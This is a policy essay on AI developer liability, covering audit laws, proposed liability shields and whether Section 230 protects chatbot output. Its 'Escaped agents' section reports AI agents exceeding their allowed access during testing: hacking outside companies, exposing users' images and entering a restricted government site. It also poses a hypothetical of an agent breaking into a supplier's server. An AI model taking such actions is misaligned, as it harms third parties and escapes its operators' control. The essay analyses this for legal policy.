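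Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, it is the first law of its kind in the nation. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations," Fathom's term for private governance bodies. These organizations may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," which is close to how courts already treat compliance with industry standards.

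Fathom accepted in the fall of 2025 that plaintiffs need to be able to have their cases heard in court, and the law preserves that. But developers now have little legal reason to volunteer for an audit. Illinois legislators avoided this problem by making audits compulsory. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), their bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

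### Protection without audits, and audits without protection

The Trump administration has proposed protecting developers without requiring them to get a certificate or meet any safety standard. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Ball, who had left the White House by then, had written in 2025 that liability protections would probably be unwise on their own.

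The clause may not cover tort suits. A fine is plainly a penalty, but damages usually compensate the victim, and the framework would let states keep enforcing general laws, including those against fraud. The law firm Alston & Bird also found the clause's scope unclear. *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, from the law firm Proskauer, called it "something like a liability shield." If the clause does reach tort suits, the businesses in the invoice case would get nothing from the developer, even if the developer had been grossly negligent. The framework only makes recommendations, so the clause will have no effect unless Congress acts.

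Ball returned to the subject in June 2026 with *What Should Be Done*, on Hyperdimensional, this time emphasizing audits. He proposes that licensed private auditors check whether the leading labs follow their own safety frameworks, and how they oversee the use of AI to build better AI. He still mentions a liability safe harbor, but only as one possible incentive for certification. The government could instead make certification compulsory, or buy models only from certified companies. Ball also expects large corporate customers to avoid uncertified labs and insurers to be reluctant to cover them. If he is right, labs would have a strong reason to seek certification even without protection from lawsuits.

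Ball concedes that auditors would at first check the labs against plans the labs wrote themselves, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the labs are in the best position to try. This is a reasonable way to begin auditing, but it makes the safe harbor harder to defend. If a certificate shows only that a company followed its own plan, a law that protects certified companies lets each of them decide what counts as reasonable care. Cullen made much the same objection 16 months earlier.

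Ball considers his proposal very close to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that month. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed verification organization twice a year.

### Escaped agents

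In 2025, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that developers should be held responsible for a model that escapes from a test, which he called a "more outlandish scenario." Several companies disclosed similar incidents in 2026. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since admitted to other incidents, in which agents exposed images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and got into a restricted Medicare site run by the Australian government. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing. Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests in May.

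Ball's safe harbor would not protect a company whose own tests caused this kind of harm. But the victims might still recover little, even if they could show that the company was careless, because negligence law usually doesn't cover financial loss or distress alone. A business that investigated a break-in may have lost only the money it spent doing so, and a person whose images leaked may have suffered only distress.

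The incidents also make misuse look like a smaller part of the problem than it did in April 2025, when Ball wrote that the liability question "principally centers on misuse by customers." It will be harder to distinguish misuse from the developer's own conduct once customers run similar agents themselves. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier, and it breaks into a supplier's server to read the price list. The customer hasn't obviously misused the agent, and the developer wasn't running it. Since Ball's immunity covers only misuse, the developer should still be open to lawsuits, but its lawyers would surely argue that the customer's vague instructions were misuse. A statute based on his plan would have to define misuse.

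Some senators want to expand liability instead. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* announced the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill that would let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a separate draft bill that would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims and override state AI rules.

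After the hacks, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Ball already accepts civil liability for a developer whose own test goes wrong. But the senators' proposal also covers misuse, and his 2025 plan would have given certified developers immunity for that.

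## Does Section 230 protect what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. It probably doesn't cover most of what a chatbot writes, because the company that built the chatbot helped to create the text, but American courts have decided only parts of the question. Some people want Section 230 to protect AI companies too, which would give AI developers less need of a new safe harbor.

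### The legal test

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because Prodigy had tried to moderate them. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress corrected the ruling in 1996. Brad Carson, a critic of Section 230 who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledged in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) that the correction was needed.

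Section 230's main provision protects a company if it provides an online service, the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information came from "another information content provider." The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. One court relied on that definition to deny protection to LiveRamp, a data company, over dossiers it helped compile, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog.

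If "in part" were read literally, a website could lose its protection for fixing a typo. Courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose a user posts that a neighbor "was not convicted" of theft. A site that corrects the post's spelling keeps its protection, but one that deletes the word "not" loses it because the deletion makes the post defamatory.

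Under a 1997 appeals court decision, *Zeran v. America Online*, a service keeps its protection even after someone warns it about a specific harmful post.

### Four versions of one accusation

Suppose a chatbot tells a homeowner that a local plumber has been convicted of fraud. The plumber has no criminal record and sues the company that runs the chatbot. The result depends on where the accusation came from.

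If the chatbot quoted a local news site word for word, Section 230 probably protects the company. In *Generative AI and Section 230*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares such output to a search engine's because someone else published the claim first. The plumber could still sue the news site.

It is harder to tell whether Section 230 protects a summary. If the news site falsely reported a conviction and the chatbot repeated this in new words, the company has a good argument for protection, because the falsehood came from the site. But if the site reported only that a customer had complained, and the chatbot turned the complaint into a conviction, the company would probably lose its protection. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that even a summary of user reviews might count as new content, and that courts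 had not yet decided the question.

A Munich court ruled against Google over such summaries after its AI Overviews, which appear above search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the court found the overviews were Google's own content. Section 230 doesn't apply in Germany, and none of the linked sources contained the false connections, so the case is weak evidence of how an American court would treat an accurate summary of a false page.

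If the chatbot invented the conviction, the company is probably not protected. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law doesn't protect anyone who creates content, even in part, and that ChatGPT creates content by definition. Their view doesn't bind a court, and "by definition" goes too far for a chatbot that is only quoting. But Wyden and Cox (2023) have a strong argument when nobody else made the accusation.

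Defenders of broader protection reply that a model only remixes and predicts other people's speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks Section 230 would therefore likely protect models. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people make all their speech by rearranging words they have encountered, so the same argument would imply that newspaper columnists do not write their own columns.

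Another theory is that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider" and the company only hosts it. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Brown (2026) cites Volokh's objection that a libeled person would then have no recourse against anyone. She also quotes law professor Jess Miers, who regards chatbots as tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions.

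Finally, suppose the homeowner dictated the accusation and the chatbot only made it sound more polite. Section 230 would probably protect the company, and the plumber could sue the homeowner. If the chatbot made up a court date and three victims, both the homeowner and the company would have contributed to the accusation. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That may be fair, but the statute has no exception for such cases, and Miers expects AI will eventually need its own immunity.

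### What courts have decided

Two rulings from March 24, 2026, come closest to testing this distinction. In both cases, people sued Meta over Facebook ads for fraudulent investments in Chinese penny stocks. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text and produced images for the ads. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in Northern California, refused to dismiss their case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta." In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs objected to how Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote themselves, and Seeborg found that Section 230 protected the company.

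Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that *Bouck* could be read as denying protection to anything new that a model writes. But the judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, and nobody had proved what Meta's tool contributed. The plaintiffs still lost in June, when Seeborg ruled that a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims because they accused Meta of making false statements that led people to buy stock. They had used that same accusation to get around Section 230. In July another judge rejected two similar suits for the same reason.

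Courts disagree more about algorithms that select content than about tools that write it. Crowell & Moring contrast two 2024 rulings. One protected X's use of AI to moderate posts. In the other, a federal appeals court ruled against TikTok, whose algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, and treated the recommendation as outside Section 230.

Plaintiffs can also sue over a product's design instead of its content. Snap's app had a "speed filter" that showed how fast the user was moving, and parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Lemmon v. Snap* that Section 230 did not block the suit, because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer and the filter was Snap's own. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball wrote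 that Snap had "been found to have tort liability." That overstates the ruling, which only let the case continue.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, proceeded similarly. The company had not claimed Section 230 as a defense by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and relied heavily on the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expression in it. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

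A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) objects that the alleged harm in *Garcia* came entirely from what the chatbot said, so a court should treat the claim as a restriction on speech. This is a serious objection to claims over particular messages, including some in the Raine suit. It is weaker against a claim that the company failed to check users' ages, because that claim doesn't depend on the wording of any one conversation.

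Section 230 also did not decide the two best-known defamation cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* after hearing evidence about ChatGPT's warnings to users and the circumstances in which the recipient read the false statement. The plaintiff also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that particular output would probably be false.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has done better so far in his suit against Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including that he had shot a man in the leg and sexually assaulted a minor. Google does not contend that the statements are true. In a motion, it argued that Starbuck had not alleged enough facts about damages, who received the statements, or "actual malice," which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether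 it is. It did not raise Section 230 in the motion. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case continue in July 2026.

Delaware's standard at this stage is very lenient, so Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. She provisionally accepted the AI's own report that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a number that may be invented. The two letters Starbuck sent Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared give him a better argument, because they could help prove that Google knew about the problem. If Section 230 applied, these warnings would make no difference under *Zeran*.

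Neither Character Technologies nor Google relied on Section 230 in these disputes. That is suggestive, but a company may avoid an argument for fear of an unfavorable precedent. In a later suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that by October 2026 the two sides were also arguing over the First Amendment.

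Section 230 has also become less valuable to the companies it does cover. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that it is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. Companies can still ask for dismissal, but if the court refuses, they will generally have to go through the rest of the case before they can appeal.

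### FAI's record

FAI's known institutional statements on Section 230 date from before ChatGPT, when it was still called the Lincoln Network. It signed a bipartisan coalition letter, *Principles for Amending Section 230* (2019), whose signatories warned that reform could harm the internet and assumed that online services "remain responsible for content they themselves create."

A year later, the first Trump administration petitioned the Federal Communications Commission to "clarify" the statute. In *Comments to the FCC on Section 230 of the Communications Act*, Johnson and Graves (2020) replied for the Lincoln Network that the agency had no authority to do this. They wanted Congress to create a nonpartisan commission to work out reforms.

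FAI appears to have taken no institutional position on whether Section 230 covers AI outputs. Applied literally, the 2019 letter would count against protecting content a chatbot makes up, but the letter was about user-generated content, so it can't be treated as a position on AI.

Ball has written little on the question. In his 2025 essay, he notes that Section 230 shields website owners from liability for third-party posts but "says nothing about software writ large." He lists social media, along with COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches, among the technologies that benefited from limits on liability, but he doesn't propose extending Section 230 to chatbots. His distinction matters for AI agents because a law about publishing other people's information would do little to protect a company whose agent broke into a server.

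In February 2025, two other FAI staff members, Joshua Levine and Luke Hogg, opposed "extending liability to developers for users' behavior" in Reason's *Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost*. They wanted the law to help people who suffer tangible harm without unduly burdening developers. They did not mention Section 230, and their argument is more about misuse than about false statements a model invents on its own.

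### Should Congress decide?

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed Section 230 protection against claims involving the use or provision of generative AI, according to American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

The bill's wording covered much more than chatbots. If a user made a defamatory image with one company's AI and posted it on another company's social network, a claim against the network would still involve the use of generative AI, even though the network didn't create the image. TechFreedom, the think tank that organized the 2019 letter, made a similar objection in a new letter with groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and R Street. FAI was not a listed signatory, but that doesn't mean it supported the bill.

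EFF would leave this to the courts, since it thinks Congress would struggle to write a good rule before judges have worked through real cases. Carson thinks the statute already excludes chatbot outputs, but he doesn't trust courts to keep reading it that way. He thinks the court in *Zeran* stretched Section 230 well beyond its text, and that Congress should make the exclusion explicit before another court stretches it to cover AI. He accepts that a platform hosting AI-made posts may still deserve protection, so a narrower bill than Hawley and Blumenthal's would meet his concern.

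Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wants Congress to extend Section 230 to AI tools, warning that frivolous claims could "decimate" small AI firms and open-source developers. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, R Street credits the law with much of the success of American technology companies. But the law protected those companies from liability for other people's words, and AI companies have grown very quickly without any assurance that it covers their models. Thierer's worry about small developers is harder to dismiss, because a lawsuit that Google can easily afford could bankrupt a startup, even one that would eventually win.

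Carson objects more broadly that a sweeping immunity stops courts from developing the law. He argues that under Section 230, judges never worked out what platforms owed the people they harmed, and that Congress later found the statute almost impossible to change. Ball makes a related argument when he defends the common law for its ability to adapt to new technology. But Carson does accept some limits on liability. His suggestions for a federal framework include mandatory insurance and safe harbors that depend on third-party review, which is close to the trade Ball proposed in 2025.
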